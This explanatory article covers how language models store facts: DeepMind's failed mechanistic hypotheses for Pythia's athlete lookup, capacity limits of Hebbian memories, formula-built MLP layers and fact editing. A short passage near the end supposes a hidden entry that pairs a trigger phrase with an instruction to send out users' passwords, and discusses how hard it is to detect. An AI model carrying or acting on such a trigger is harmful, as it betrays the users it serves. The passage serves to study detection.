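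The step before the lookup, in which a model combines fragments of words and names into meaningful units, may be easier to explain. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues analyse this step from the weights alone in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*. Earlier studies mostly had to choose inputs and components and observe how the model's behaviour changed, so their conclusions could depend on those choices.

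### Does each neuron go straight from name to facts?

The five layers can't just add up evidence from the two names. Suppose the score for basketball were a contribution from the first name plus one from the last name. The scores of Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan would then have the same total as those of Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan, so the model could not give high scores to both real players and low scores to both invented ones.

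A neuron can solve this by responding only when both parts are present. Let *m* be 1 if the first name is Michael and *j* be 1 if the last name is Jordan, and let both be 0 otherwise. A neuron that computes

max(0, m + j − 1)

outputs 1 for Michael Jordan and 0 for Michael Smith or Keith Jordan. (Pythia's neurons use a smoothed version of this function.) Having one such neuron for each athlete would be easy to understand but would waste neurons. Nanda and colleagues expect that Pythia 2.8B knows more than 50,000 facts, and its early layers must also handle every other kind of text.

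In the first hypothesis, athletes therefore share neurons. Each neuron responds to many athletes and promotes all the known facts about them, and each athlete activates many neurons. A neuron shared by Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan can detect only "Michael or Tim" together with "Jordan or Duncan", so it also responds to Tim Jordan, and it promotes facts about both players whenever it is active. But each athlete activates a different set of neurons, so the whole set promotes the correct facts while the errors largely cancel. The team called this single-step detokenization, because each neuron maps the tokens of a name directly to facts.

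If this were right, the five layers could work in parallel, with none using another's output. To test this, Google DeepMind took each pair of layers and replaced what the earlier one passes to the later one with its average. Performance fell significantly, especially when the earlier layer was layer 2. This is evidence against the hypothesis, but it isn't conclusive, because layer 2 might apply the same change to every name, such as doubling the last name's vector, and later layers might depend on that change.

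The hypothesis also predicts that the same neurons matter for every fact about a person. The researchers found nine facts about Michael Jordan that the model gets right, including his sport, his shirt number, the year he entered the NBA and the film he starred in. They set each neuron in the five layers to its average value, one at a time, and measured the effect on each of the nine answers. The neurons that mattered for one fact were mostly not the ones that mattered for another. Only one pair of facts showed even a moderate correlation, the year he joined the NBA and the year of an Olympics, possibly because both answers are years. A network can sometimes compensate for the loss of a neuron, which makes such tests harder to interpret, but the simple version of the hypothesis does not allow for such compensation.

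A third test looked for the neurons that actually combine the two names. Let E stand for a neuron's average activation over a group of names. The researchers computed

X = E(Michael Jordan) − E(other first names with Jordan) − E(Michael with other last names) + E(neither).

X is 1 for a neuron that responds only to the full name, 0 for one that adds up the two parts, and −1 for one that responds equally to either part or to both. The Google DeepMind researchers measured how much each neuron's nonlinear function adds to X, to separate neurons that combine the names from neurons that pass on a combination made earlier. They then counted only each neuron's direct influence on head 20 of layer 16. For the median athlete, this accounted for about 23% of the total effect, while the hypothesis predicts nearly all of it. The researchers consider this strong evidence against the hypothesis but do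 not want to rely on it too heavily, because the measure takes differences of differences and required many subjective choices.

The three tests have different weaknesses but all give evidence against single-step detokenization, so it is very probably false, and there are intermediate steps between the name and the sport.

### Hashing, then looking up

A hash function turns an input into an output that looks random, so even similar inputs get dissimilar outputs. The second hypothesis was that the first few MLPs do this to names. Michael Jordan's vector would become nearly perpendicular to every other name's, including Michael Smith's. Later layers would then look up the scrambled vectors. Scrambling makes lookup much easier because a single neuron can detect baseball players if its input weights are the sum of their scrambled vectors. The neuron will not respond to a made-up mixture of two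 players' names.

The pure form of the hypothesis implies that no readout can find the sport in the hashing layers, because all the knowledge enters during the lookup. The researchers trained a new linear readout after each layer on 80% of the names and tested it on the remaining 20%. Accuracy was about 50% before any of the five MLPs had acted, because the sport can be guessed from some names. It then rose fairly smoothly, with a larger step between layers 4 and 5. Pure hashing also can't distinguish known names from invented ones, but the early MLPs produced larger outputs for known names, even in layer 1, before the lookup starts.

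The third result was more favourable. If a layer preserves the additive structure of names, its average output for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan equals its average output for Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan. Researchers at Google DeepMind measured the distance between the two averages on a scale where 0 means the structure is intact and 1 means the swapped names are no closer than unrelated ones. They found values of about 0.6 to 0.7 for most of the MLPs' outputs. Layers with random weights also break the structure, but significantly less. Trained layers therefore do something that resembles hashing, though this need not be their main function.

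The researchers also found one neuron, in layer 5, that looks like part of a lookup. Given a random baseball player and a random athlete from another sport, it responds more strongly to the baseball player about 89% of the time. Fixing it at its average value raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. The neuron partly amplifies evidence that earlier layers found. But when the researchers removed the directions that carry this evidence, it still responded more strongly to the baseball player 83% of the time, so it does more than amplify. On Wikipedia text, it also responded to the first word of "External links", so it isn't a pure baseball detector.

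To test what the neuron adds, one of the researchers removed from each athlete's vector everything it shared with the vectors of the other 1,500 or so athletes. The neuron could still pick out baseball players about 60% of the time, where chance is 50%. The same result would appear if every baseball player's vector were a common "baseball" direction plus a lot of noise. Noisy examples don't pin down the common direction exactly, so some of it would survive the removal. Google DeepMind included the experiment, which at first looked like evidence of a separate entry for each athlete, to show how such tests can mislead.

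The strong form of hash-and-lookup is false, but the team thinks a partial form may be true. Early layers would mostly scramble names but also encode some information about the sport, and later layers would strengthen that information. This fits all the results, but it would also have fitted many others, so it explains little. Nobody can use it to predict the model's answer for a particular name until someone can state how much scrambling happens and which neurons perform the lookup.

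### Many weak votes

Google DeepMind mentions a third possibility, that each neuron is a poor classifier and the network adds up the outputs of many of them. This can work well. If 10,001 independent voters answer a yes-or-no question and each is right 51% of the time, about 5,100 of them vote correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 50, so the majority is right about 98% of the time. Each voter has almost no effect on the result, and studying one would reveal almost nothing about how the group decides.

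The team reports no test of this idea, and its other results don't fit the simplest version well. Holding one baseball neuron fixed affected the loss more than it would if all votes were equally weak, and the layers depend on each other's outputs instead of voting separately. When a reader of *Fact Finding* suggested that the five layers perform much the same computation in parallel, Nanda replied that cutting the connections between them breaks things. The model could still rely on a few strong neurons in addition to thousands of weak ones.

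The researchers expected these layers to resist explanation in large part because computation can be spread across many neurons. If a feature lies along a direction that combines many neurons, each neuron's nonlinear function can affect it, and in principle one has to understand them all. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to be less pessimistic. Arora and colleagues compared neurons with the features found by sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite a layer's activity as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. They found that the neurons were an equally sparse set of features, and they now trace circuits through them directly.

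Sparse circuits would make each fact easier to explain, but perhaps not the table as a whole. If recalling Michael Jordan's sport takes 50 neurons and recalling Tim Duncan's takes a different 50, each explanation is short. But covering all 1,500 athletes then takes 1,500 explanations, which together could be far longer than a list of the athletes and their sports.

### Microfeatures and macrofeatures

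Google DeepMind argues that the failures reflect a more basic obstacle, though the researchers might just not have found the right hypothesis. The argument relies on a distinction between microfeatures, which describe one example or a small group of closely related ones (such as "is Michael Jordan"), and macrofeatures, which describe many examples (such as "first name is George").

The team illustrates the difference with coloured points on a plane. In one picture, the points form nine clusters in a checkerboard pattern, and each cluster has its own colour. A network can identify a point's cluster and answer with that cluster's colour, so "belongs to cluster 4" is a useful macrofeature. In the other picture, the team coloured scattered points at random. A point's position gives no clue to its colour, so a network can learn the colours only by storing them all.

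The argument is that a task of pure memorization has no macrofeatures that help with the answer, because a network could use any such feature to make better guesses about new examples. The exception is the answer itself, which the network has to look up before it can use it. Any value inside the network must therefore represent either an irrelevant macrofeature or an arbitrary combination of microfeatures. Pythia has many irrelevant macrofeatures. For example, "first name is George" persists through all five layers, but it doesn't explain how the model links George Brett to baseball.

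A neuron can always be described exactly as a combination of microfeatures. If we record the neuron's output for every athlete, the neuron equals a sum with one term per athlete, where each term is the recorded output multiplied by that athlete's microfeature. In this sense, every neuron is a lookup table, and the network's answer is a sum of these tables.

Any network can be described by a lookup table if we limit it to a finite list of inputs. We could describe a neuron that detects vertical edges by listing its output on 70,000 images, but "there is an edge on the left" is much shorter and also covers new images. Pure memorization has no such shorter description, which is why the team thinks the full table is the only option.

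### What the argument leaves open

The argument is convincing for concepts that describe athletes, because there is no reason to expect a step such as "tall" or "from Chicago" between the name and the sport. But an intermediate value can have a clear role in retrieval without describing the athlete. A hash table turns a name into a number and uses the number as a position in memory. That number is an arbitrary function of the name, so it would count as uninterpretable under the argument, yet a programmer can easily explain what it is for. Hazy Research's *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (2026) describes a neural counterpart, an MLP that compares its input with stored keys and returns the stored values weighted by similarity.

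The mechanism may have a short account even without useful macrofeatures. Hash-and-lookup would have been one, but the measurements contradicted it. The Google DeepMind team accepts that such accounts are possible but doubts that they would be much use. Even if lookup were a sum of weak votes, the team says it is unclear what anyone could do with that knowledge when the intermediate values still have no meaning.

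The claim that Pythia's lookup has no short mechanism therefore depends on weaker evidence, the failure of two specific hypotheses in one model. Nanda and colleagues also give a general reason to expect no short mechanism, which is that training fits a curve to data and nothing strongly favors a tidy way of storing arbitrary pairs. They also trained small networks with one or two MLP layers to assign random labels to pairs of integers, where they knew all the data and no hints about the labels could leak in. These networks were no easier to interpret. They left the experiments out of the series because the results were all negative, so outsiders cannot judge how thoroughly they searched.

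Editing a single entry may not reveal where it is stored. A reader of *Fact Finding* proposed retraining the five layers to change one athlete's sport, then checking which weights had changed. Nanda objected that a changed answer doesn't prove that the old entry is gone. Earlier work on editing facts appears to have inserted "louder" facts that drown out the originals. The weights that change might therefore show where there was room for an override.

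### Rules of thumb and mnemonics

Recalling real facts is rarely pure memorization. In tasks that mix memorization with general rules, which Google DeepMind calls "memorisation with rules of thumb", we can hope to find meaningful intermediate steps for the cases that follow the rules, but not for the exceptions.

The readout taken before any of the five MLPs had acted, which was right 50% of the time, gives a rough idea of how close this task is to pure memorization. Specifying one of three equally common sports takes log₂ 3, or 1.585, bits. Suppose the hint from the name is right half the time for every athlete, and the other two sports are equally likely when it is wrong. Specifying the sport still takes 1.5 bits, a saving of only 5%. If the hint instead determines the sport for a quarter of the athletes and is useless for the rest, the readout is again right half the time, but the saving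 is 25%. In both cases, most of the table is arbitrary. The arbitrary share may be somewhat higher for athletes in general than for the selected 1,500, because the filter also kept any unknown athletes whose names happened to suggest the right sport.

Models might also use mnemonics instead of storing each memorized fact as a separate entry. A person learning base64, a code that writes data as letters and digits, could remember that "VA==" stands for T by thinking of VAT, the abbreviation for value added tax. Language models may similarly store one fact as a function of others by amplifying a coincidence. This is an untested conjecture, but it would explain why the circuits look so disorderly.

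Mnemonics would also complicate the argument from macrofeatures. Value added tax is a meaningful concept that someone inspecting the network could recognize, but it helps with only one entry in the table. Mnemonics also would not shorten a table of random facts, because identifying which coincidence to use takes, on average, at least as many bits as the coincidence saves. They might help a network learn from fewer examples, but an explanation of how it recalls each fact would be longer than the list of facts.

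### The table is far shorter than the weights

The lookup table for this task is small. Sports for 1,500 athletes take at most 1,500 × log₂ 3, or about 2,400 bits (300 bytes), if the reader already has the names in an agreed order. Otherwise the table must also include the names. Each name is two tokens from a vocabulary of about 50,000 and takes 31 bits, which brings the total to roughly 49,000 bits, or 6 kilobytes. If the names are given and the table only has to match the extracted subnetwork's accuracy of 86%, the minimum is about 1,300 bits by the standard formula for lossy compression, assuming the sports are equally common.

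The five layers are enormously larger. Each token's vector has 2,560 dimensions, and each MLP has about 10,000 neurons (10,240, if the hidden layer has the usual four times the width of the vector). Every MLP has one matrix going into the neurons and one coming out, so the number of weights is

5 × 2 × 2,560 × 10,240 ≈ 262 million.

At 16 bits each, they take about 4.2 billion bits, which is 1.8 million times as long as the list of sports and about 85,000 times as long as the table with names.

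These layers therefore can't be called incompressible as a way of recalling 1,500 sports. Even at the 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured on invented biographies, the layers could store about 520 million bits, some 220,000 times as many as are needed for the sports. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch as a weakness of their analysis, because 1,500 facts leave the role of most of the 50,000 neurons they were trying to explain undetermined.

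The claim can hold only for everything the layers store together, because the same weights process every other text the model reads and contain at least eight other facts about Michael Jordan. The team's best guess is that early MLPs recognize a name or phrase spread over several tokens and produce a vector, a "multi-token embedding", from which later layers can read many attributes. A complete table would need a row for every such phrase and a column for every attribute, and nobody has measured its size. Even 50,000 facts at 10 bits each would fill only a thousandth of the available room. The rest may hold other facts, general skills such as grammar, or nothing useful.

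As with Guo and Li's random strings, a list of the stored entries doesn't cover other inputs, such as Tim Jordan. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion two-token names, almost all of them meaningless. Listing one of three sports for each would take about 4 billion bits, which happens to be nearly as many as the weights take. An explanation of 300 bytes can be perfect on real athletes, but for arbitrary pairs of tokens the weights may be about the best description available, unless someone finds the mechanism.

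There are too many long inputs to list in a table, so early layers can be treated as a lookup table only if their output depends mainly on the last few tokens. Nanda and colleagues tested this by giving Pythia shortened passages of ordinary text and comparing the resulting vectors with those from the full passages. In early layers, the cosine similarity (1 for identical directions) was above 0.9, though often below 0.95. Vectors for punctuation and common words such as "and" depended much more on distant text. A table indexed by recent tokens therefore approximates the early layers well for names, but less well for the rest of a sentence.

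The researchers recommend treating the lookup as a black box, much as people already treat the table that assigns a vector to each token. Interpretability research would then focus on what the looked-up vectors represent and how later layers use them. Nanda, who led the project, later called its results fairly negative and said they had moved him away from trying to fully reverse-engineer models.

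Nanda and colleagues point out that treating the layers as a black box makes it hard to verify that one has found every fact they supply. As a partial check, they suggest measuring how much of the model's performance on representative text the known facts can account for. Any shortfall would reflect both facts missing from the list and whatever else the layers do.

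## Fact-storing layers built from a formula: explaining a lookup without listing its contents

Google DeepMind's researchers started with a trained network and searched for its mechanism. Other researchers choose the mechanism themselves by writing a formula that turns a table of facts into weights, then measure how well the resulting layer works. If a short formula can store any table, a lookup doesn't need a complicated mechanism, even when its contents have no short description.

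### Storing facts in a single matrix

The simplest formula of this kind builds a linear associative memory, which consists of one matrix. Each fact pairs a key vector *k* with a value vector *v*. Multiplying every entry of *v* by every entry of *k* gives a matrix, written v kᵀ, and the memory is the sum of these matrices over all *n* facts:

W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + … + vₙkₙᵀ.

To look up a query *q*, we multiply it by *W*:

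W q = (k₁·q) v₁ + (k₂·q) v₂ + … + (kₙ·q) vₙ.

The output is a mixture of all the stored values, each weighted by how much its key overlaps with the query. A value's score is its dot product with this output, and the memory returns the highest-scoring value. *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (Barnfield, Kim and colleagues, 2026) credits the design to Teuvo Kohonen's 1972 work. Researchers also call it a Hebbian memory, after the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed that connections between nerve cells strengthen when the cells are active together.

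Suppose a memory stores the countries of three cities, with these keys:

Lyon = (0.6, 0.8, 0), Grenoble = (0.6, 0, 0.8), Turin = (1, 0, 0).

Every key has length 1. Turin's key has an overlap of 0.6 with each of the French cities, and the two French cities have an overlap of 0.36 with each other. Let the vectors for France and Italy have length 1 and be at right angles. The scores are then:

| Query | Score of France | Score of Italy | Answer |
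|---|---|---|---|
| Lyon | 1 + 0.36 = 1.36 | 0.6 | France |
| Grenoble | 1 + 0.36 = 1.36 | 0.6 | France |
| Turin | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | 1 | France (wrong) |

The 1 in each row is the signal from the fact we asked about, and the rest is cross-talk from the other facts. If the memory held only Lyon and Turin, looking up Turin would correctly return Italy, with a score of 1 against 0.6 for France. Adding Grenoble makes the lookup return France, because the cross-talk from Lyon and Grenoble together is larger than the signal, though neither amount is large enough alone.

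A different matrix can store all three facts. If we add Turin's entry again at half strength, Italy's score rises to 1.5 for Turin and to only 0.9 for the French cities, so all three answers are right. The plain sum is therefore not always the best way to fill the matrix.

### How many facts fit

Barnfield and colleagues analyse memories with random keys and values in *d* dimensions, where each of the *n* facts has its own value. The correct value has a score of about 1. Each of the other facts contributes to a wrong value's score a product of two small overlaps, each of size about 1/√d, and *n* such products with random signs add up to about √n/d. With 1,000 dimensions and 10,000 facts, a typical wrong score is 0.1 above or below zero. But the correct value has to beat the largest of 10,000 wrong scores, which is about √(2 ln n), or 4.3, times as large as a typical one. This largest wrong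 score reaches 1 when

d² = 2 n ln n.

In May 2026, Barnfield's group and Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (*Factual recall in linear associative memories*, 2026) independently conjectured that this limit holds however we choose the matrix's entries. Barnfield and colleagues have since proved it. When *d* is large, a matrix that stores all the facts almost certainly exists if *d*² is above the threshold by any fixed proportion, and almost certainly doesn't if *d*² is below it by any fixed proportion.

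For 1,000 dimensions, the formula gives a limit of about 46,000 facts. Picking one of 46,000 values takes 15.5 bits, so the million weights hold about 0.7 bits each, less than the 2 to 3.6 bits that other researchers measured in well-trained transformers. Memories of practical size can store somewhat more than the formula's limit. The trained matrices that Giorlandino and colleagues tested exceeded it, and their calculation predicts that capacity approaches the limit very slowly as *d* grows.

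The plain sum needs four times as many weights for the same number of facts, d² = 8 n ln n, because cross-talk also shifts the correct scores up or down. The correct score must exceed every wrong score for all the facts, including the one whose correct score is lowest, so the average correct score must be about twice the largest wrong score that a typical query produces. With 1,000 dimensions, the plain sum can store only about 13,000 facts.

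To prove that a matrix can do better, Barnfield and colleagues use the same kind of repair as in the Turin example. They divide the dimensions into a main block and a reserve. The main block stores every fact with the plain sum, and the reserve stores again the facts that failed or nearly failed, each at the strength it lacks. The design isn't yet practical, because the reserve takes up 1/(ln n)^(1/8) of the dimensions. That share shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, but so slowly that it is still 72% for a million facts. Still, the design's description is only a few lines longer than that of the plain sum.

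Gradient descent also finds matrices that outperform the plain sum. Giorlandino and colleagues trained matrices on random tables and compared the scores of correct and wrong values. The wrong scores kept the bell-shaped distribution that random cross-talk produces. The correct scores clustered just above the level needed to exceed the highest wrong score, whereas in the plain sum they spread widely around a higher average. So the trained matrix gives each fact about as much strength as it needs to be recalled correctly.

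We can state this difference in a sentence, but it is a statistical description. Giorlandino and colleagues also predict the distribution of the trained matrix's singular values (the factors by which it stretches different directions), and their simulations match the prediction well. Neither result gives the value of any particular weight. Some of the weights are also redundant. In the same analysis, passing the input through a hidden layer a quarter as wide as the vectors halves the number of weights but keeps about 62% of the memory's capacity.

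### From one matrix to an MLP layer

The dimension of the vectors limits what a single matrix can store. An MLP layer can hold more facts at the same dimension if it has more neurons. Garcia and colleagues give a recipe for filling such a layer without any training:

1. Fill two matrices, *A* and *G*, with random numbers. Each has one row for each of the layer's *m* neurons and one column for each of the *d* dimensions.
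2. Multiply each key by both matrices, and multiply the two results together entry by entry. This gives *m* numbers for each key: φ(k) = (A k) ⊙ (G k).
3. Build the output matrix as a Hebbian sum, with φ(k) in place of the key: B = v₁φ(k₁)ᵀ + v₂φ(k₂)ᵀ + …, and rescale it.

The finished layer computes MLP(x) = B((A x) ⊙ (G x)). Current language models use similar layers but apply a nonlinear function to either A x or G x before multiplying the two.

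The output is again a mixture of stored values, but with different weights. With random *A* and *G*, the similarity between φ(k) and φ(q) is on average proportional to (k·q)². Each row of *A* contributes a factor whose average is k·q, the matching row of *G* contributes another, and the two are independent, so their averages multiply. Squaring leaves a perfect match at 1 and shrinks partial matches. In the cities example, Turin's overlaps of 0.6 become 0.36, so France's score for Turin falls from 1.2 to 0.72 and Italy scores highest without a repair. A layer with few neurons only approximates the square, with errors of about 1/√m.

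The margin of a fact is the difference between the correct value's score and a competitor's. Garcia and colleagues prove that, for *F* facts with random keys and values, the smallest margin is with high probability at least

1 − C √(F ln F / (m d)),

where *C* is a constant. The 1 is the signal and the second term is the cross-talk. When the researchers built such layers and measured their margins, the formula fitted closely (R² of at least 0.97). The margin is positive as long as *m d* exceeds a constant multiple of F ln F. The number of weights *P* is proportional to *m d*, so the number of facts a layer can hold grows as P / log P. Doubling the neurons nearly doubles the facts.

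This growth rate matches the minimum from the counting argument if every weight takes a fixed number of bits. But the proof needs weights that become slightly more precise as the layer grows, so the total number of bits exceeds the minimum by a logarithmic factor. The constant factor in the growth rate also matters, and Garcia and colleagues measured it by looking for the narrowest layer that could perfectly store a random table of up to 16,384 facts.

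The version of the recipe that needs the fewest weights adjusts *A* and *G* instead of leaving them random. It first adjusts *G* to bring the outputs as close as possible to the right values, then adjusts *A* in the same way. Finally, it whitens the features, which means rescaling them so that they vary equally in all directions. An earlier construction by Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) needs 10 to 104 times as many weights as this version, but this version needs 6 to 10 times as many as a layer trained by gradient descent.

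### What the recipe explains

The recipe is the same whether the table holds capitals, birthdays or random pairs, and the recipe and table together determine every weight. In one experiment, Garcia and colleagues used the recipe to store who wrote each of 16,384 books in a layer with 1,024 neurons and 256-dimensional vectors. The layer's 786,432 weights take 12.6 million bits at 16 bits each. The table takes at most about 229,000 bits, since picking one of 16,384 authors takes 14 bits. The rest of the model supplies the vectors for books and authors. The table, a page of code and a random seed are enough to reproduce the layer from those vectors, and together they are about 55 times shorter than its weights.

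This description also covers inputs that aren't in the table. The layer's response to a meaningless vector follows from the same sum over stored facts, so the cross-talk has a short description that anyone can use without training a network. A list of the stored facts doesn't help in this way for a trained layer, because we don't know the formula that connects the list to the weights. Hazy Research, the Stanford group behind this work, claims that it can understand exactly how these layers store facts because it can construct them in closed form, and this is true of the layers it builds.

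A mechanism-only explanation gives the formula for building the layer but omits the table of facts. It is very short, and it answers several useful questions, such as how many facts a layer can hold. The margin formula predicts this number roughly, and it shows that retrieval starts to fail beyond it because cross-talk grows with every added fact while the signal stays the same.

We can also predict how well the layer copes with imprecise queries without knowing any of the facts it stores. Inside a transformer, attention layers collect the key from the surrounding text and pass on only an approximation of it. Garcia and colleagues inserted fact-storing layers of different widths into a one-layer transformer. A layer on its own retrieved every fact as soon as its smallest margin was above zero, but the transformer's accuracy lagged until the margin was well above zero. For layers built from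 the formula, the error that the layer can tolerate in a query is on the order of √(d / (F log F)). If the number of facts F quadruples and the vectors' dimension d stays the same, the tolerated error falls to slightly less than half.

*Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, a blog post by Dugan, Garcia and colleagues on an earlier version of this research, reports that spacing the value vectors further apart lets a layer store more facts but makes it harder for a transformer to use. They found that a layer's usefulness depended on its Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which it can magnify a small change in its input.

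We can also use the recipe to predict the effects of edits. To change the answer for key *k* from *v* to *v′*, we add (v′ − v)φ(k)ᵀ to the output matrix. This shifts the output for every other key in the direction v′ − v, by an amount proportional to that key's similarity to *k*. An edit is therefore most likely to damage the facts whose keys most resemble the edited key, and the damage accumulates over repeated edits.

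### Editing facts by replacing the layer

Garcia and colleagues avoid this accumulation by replacing the whole layer with a new one that stores the revised table. They tested this on the books and authors, in a one-layer transformer that had learned to use a fixed fact-storing layer. After changing 10% of the authors, they compared the swap with three existing methods that adjust the layer's weights directly. The overall score combines accuracy on edited facts, on rephrased questions about them, and on facts that should not have changed.

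| Method | Edited facts correct | Other facts still correct | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing the layer | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| AlphaEdit | 48.2% | 76.6% | 55.0% |
| MEMIT | 0.4% | 99.5% | 0.5% |
| ROME | 83.4% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

ROME applies a separate update for each edit. It changed most of the 1,638 facts it was meant to change but ruined nearly all the others, as one would expect if each update interferes with the rest of the table.

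The layers in this comparison were trained by gradient descent. Layers built from the formula did almost as well, scoring above 98% overall, against 84.7% for the best competing method on that model. Garcia and colleagues used an unusual transformer. They removed the connections that let information bypass the MLP layer, fixed the vectors for books and authors, and added a small separate module to learn the sentence patterns. It isn't clear that a swap would work in an ordinary language model, where a layer does many things besides storing one table.

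Building the replacement layer for the swap also requires the complete revised table, including the 90% of facts that don't change. Someone who understood the mechanism perfectly but had no copy of the table couldn't build it. The competing methods work with much less information, so their task is harder.

The table also doesn't fully determine how a layer behaves in use. Garcia and colleagues trained one layer to reproduce each author's vector closely, and another of the same size only to rank the right author first. The second layer answered every question correctly on its own, but the transformer containing it reached only about 90% accuracy.

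### Does training find this recipe?

Garcia and colleagues prove a theorem that they summarize as "MLPs are Hebbian Memories". It applies to any layer of the form MLP(x) = B φ(x), whether trained or built. Choose some inputs x₁, …, x_F and record the layer's own outputs y₁, …, y_F. Store these pairs in a Hebbian sum and divide by *F*. Since each yᵢ equals B φ(xᵢ), the result is

(1/F) Σ yᵢ φ(xᵢ)ᵀ = B S, where S = (1/F) Σ φ(xᵢ) φ(xᵢ)ᵀ.

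The matrix *S* records how the features vary together over the chosen inputs. Multiplying by its inverse (the whitening step) recovers *B* exactly. A whitened Hebbian memory of these pairs therefore gives the same output as the original layer on every input, including inputs outside the chosen set.

The proof works for any inputs for which *S* has an inverse, which requires at least as many inputs as neurons. The inputs don't have to be facts that the layer learned. If a layer had learned to add numbers, we could equally use the theorem to write it as a memory of whichever sums we picked. Similarly, we can reconstruct any straight line from two of its points, but that doesn't make the line a record of them. Because the theorem is an algebraic identity, it can't show whether training produces a memory, or which kind.

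It doesn't shorten the description of a trained layer either. The recorded pairs replace *B*, but we still need *A* and *G*, which make up two-thirds of the weights. A random seed specifies both in the simplest formula-built layer, but in a trained layer gradient descent has changed them in ways that nobody has summarized.

A different recipe shows that we can't infer a layer's mechanism from how efficiently it stores a table. In *Our In-House Recipe for Juicy, Fact-Stuffed MLPs*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues first use a random projection to give each value a short code, whose length grows only as the logarithm of the number of values. They then solve linear equations to find weights that produce exactly the right code for each stored key, so the design doesn't rely on partial matches being weak. A final matrix expands the code into a full vector. For random vectors, the number of weights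 grows at the same rate as in the Hebbian recipe. The identity also holds for this layer if *S* has an inverse, so knowing that a layer is a whitened Hebbian memory doesn't tell us which recipe built it.

The direct evidence suggests that training does something related to the Hebbian recipe but more efficient. In a single matrix, trained memories balance their scores in a way that the plain sum doesn't. In an MLP, they use several times fewer weights than the best formula. Google DeepMind's finding that Pythia's early layers depend on one another's outputs also counts against the simplest way of applying the recipe to that model, which is to have a single layer do the whole lookup.

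Garcia and colleagues also tested the recipe on vectors from a real language model. They recorded 500,000 inputs and outputs of the middle MLP layer of Qwen3-0.6B, then built new layers to store samples of up to 16,384 of these pairs. The required layer size grew at the predicted rate. This is a meaningful test because real vectors crowd together more than random ones, which increases cross-talk. But it shows only that a formula-built layer can store those pairs, not how Qwen's own layer produces them. According to Hazy Research, how pretrained language models store facts is an open question.

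Some predictions hold for trained layers even if those layers don't follow the formula. Dugan and colleagues define the decodability of a set of value vectors as, roughly, how clearly one can separate each value from all the others. Decodability predicted how many weights a layer needs for a given table, with an R² above 0.97, both for trained layers and for layers built from several different formulas. Capacity therefore seems to depend largely on how the vectors are arranged, which affects any mechanism. So an explanation that describes only the mechanism could predict a trained layer's capacity correctly even if it is wrong about how that layer works.

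### Describing the contents by reference

An explanation can include a table's contents without listing them by referring to a copy the reader already has, such as an atlas for a table of capitals. The conditional description length of *x* given *y* is the number of bits needed to state *x* to someone who has *y*. In the version based on Kolmogorov complexity, it is the length of the shortest program that prints *x* from the input *y*.

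The reference describes what the network ought to answer, and the network's own mistakes come on top. Suppose a reference work contains *N* facts, each with one of *V* possible answers, and a network gets a fraction *e* of them wrong. If the mistakes have no pattern, stating them takes about

N H(e) + e N log₂(V − 1)

bits, where H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e). The first term identifies the facts that the network gets wrong, and the second gives its wrong answers. A million facts with 1,000 possible answers take about 10 million bits to list. With an error rate of 2%, referring to the source and listing the exceptions takes about 340,000 bits. With an error rate of 20%, it takes 2.7 million. The saving is large in both cases, but an exact description of a network that often makes things up is still far too long to read.

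Real mistakes have some pattern. Bojie Li found in tests that larger models know more obscure facts, so a rule such as "the model is usually wrong about subjects that rarely appear on the web" would predict many of the errors. The wrong answers themselves may also be partly predictable, since an invented founding year is probably plausible.

Estimating the overall error rate takes far fewer queries than finding every error. Testing the network on 1,000 randomly chosen entries is enough to estimate an error rate of 2% to within about one percentage point, but it would find only about 20 of the 20,000 errors. For a reader who cares about average accuracy, the reference and the estimated error rate may be a sufficient explanation.

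The method also needs a reference that contains what the network stored. No encyclopedia lists the private phone numbers or the fictional characters' birthdays in a model's training data. The developer could use the training data itself as the reference, but most outsiders don't have it. Even the developer would have to find out which parts the model retained.

### Looking for one dangerous entry

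Suppose that one of a million entries pairs an obscure trigger phrase with an instruction to send out the user's passwords. The Hebbian recipe is the same with or without this entry, and its predictions about capacity and noise are practically the same too. The entry adds one term to a sum of a million terms. Terms that point in random directions partly cancel, so the whole sum is only about 1,000 times as large as one term, but a 0.1% change would still be hard to notice without knowing where to look. An explanation that refers to an encyclopedia for the layer's contents would omit the entry, and testing a random sample of the encyclopedia's facts wouldn't reveal it.

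Understanding the mechanism can still make the search easier. In a linear memory, the lookup also works backwards. Multiplying a value by the transpose of *W* gives a mixture of keys, each weighted by how much its stored value overlaps with that value. An investigator worried about a particular output could therefore multiply it by the transpose and score a list of possible trigger phrases against the result. This takes one multiplication by the matrix instead of one for each phrase. But the investigator has to know which output to look for and have the real trigger on the list. Someone who doesn't know what the dangerous entry might be still has to go through the contents.

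## Removing memorized text from OLMo-2: can the arbitrary part be separated?

Explaining a language model would be much easier if its memorized content sat in a part of the weights that we could remove. We could describe that part by reference to its source, or ignore it, and look for short explanations of the rest. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, looked for such a part in OLMo-2 7B, a 7-billion-parameter model with public training data. They edited three of the model's layers, deleting weights that matter for very few texts. Afterwards the model could recite almost none of its training text but did about as well as before on logical reasoning. It also made far more mistakes in arithmetic, which would be surprising if the deleted weights held only arbitrary data.

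### Why memorized directions look flat

We can picture a network's loss (its prediction error) as the height of a landscape with one horizontal dimension for each weight. Training ends near the bottom of a valley, and the curvature in a direction measures how sharply the ground rises on either side. The curvature is *c* if moving the weights a small distance ε in that direction raises the loss by about ½cε².

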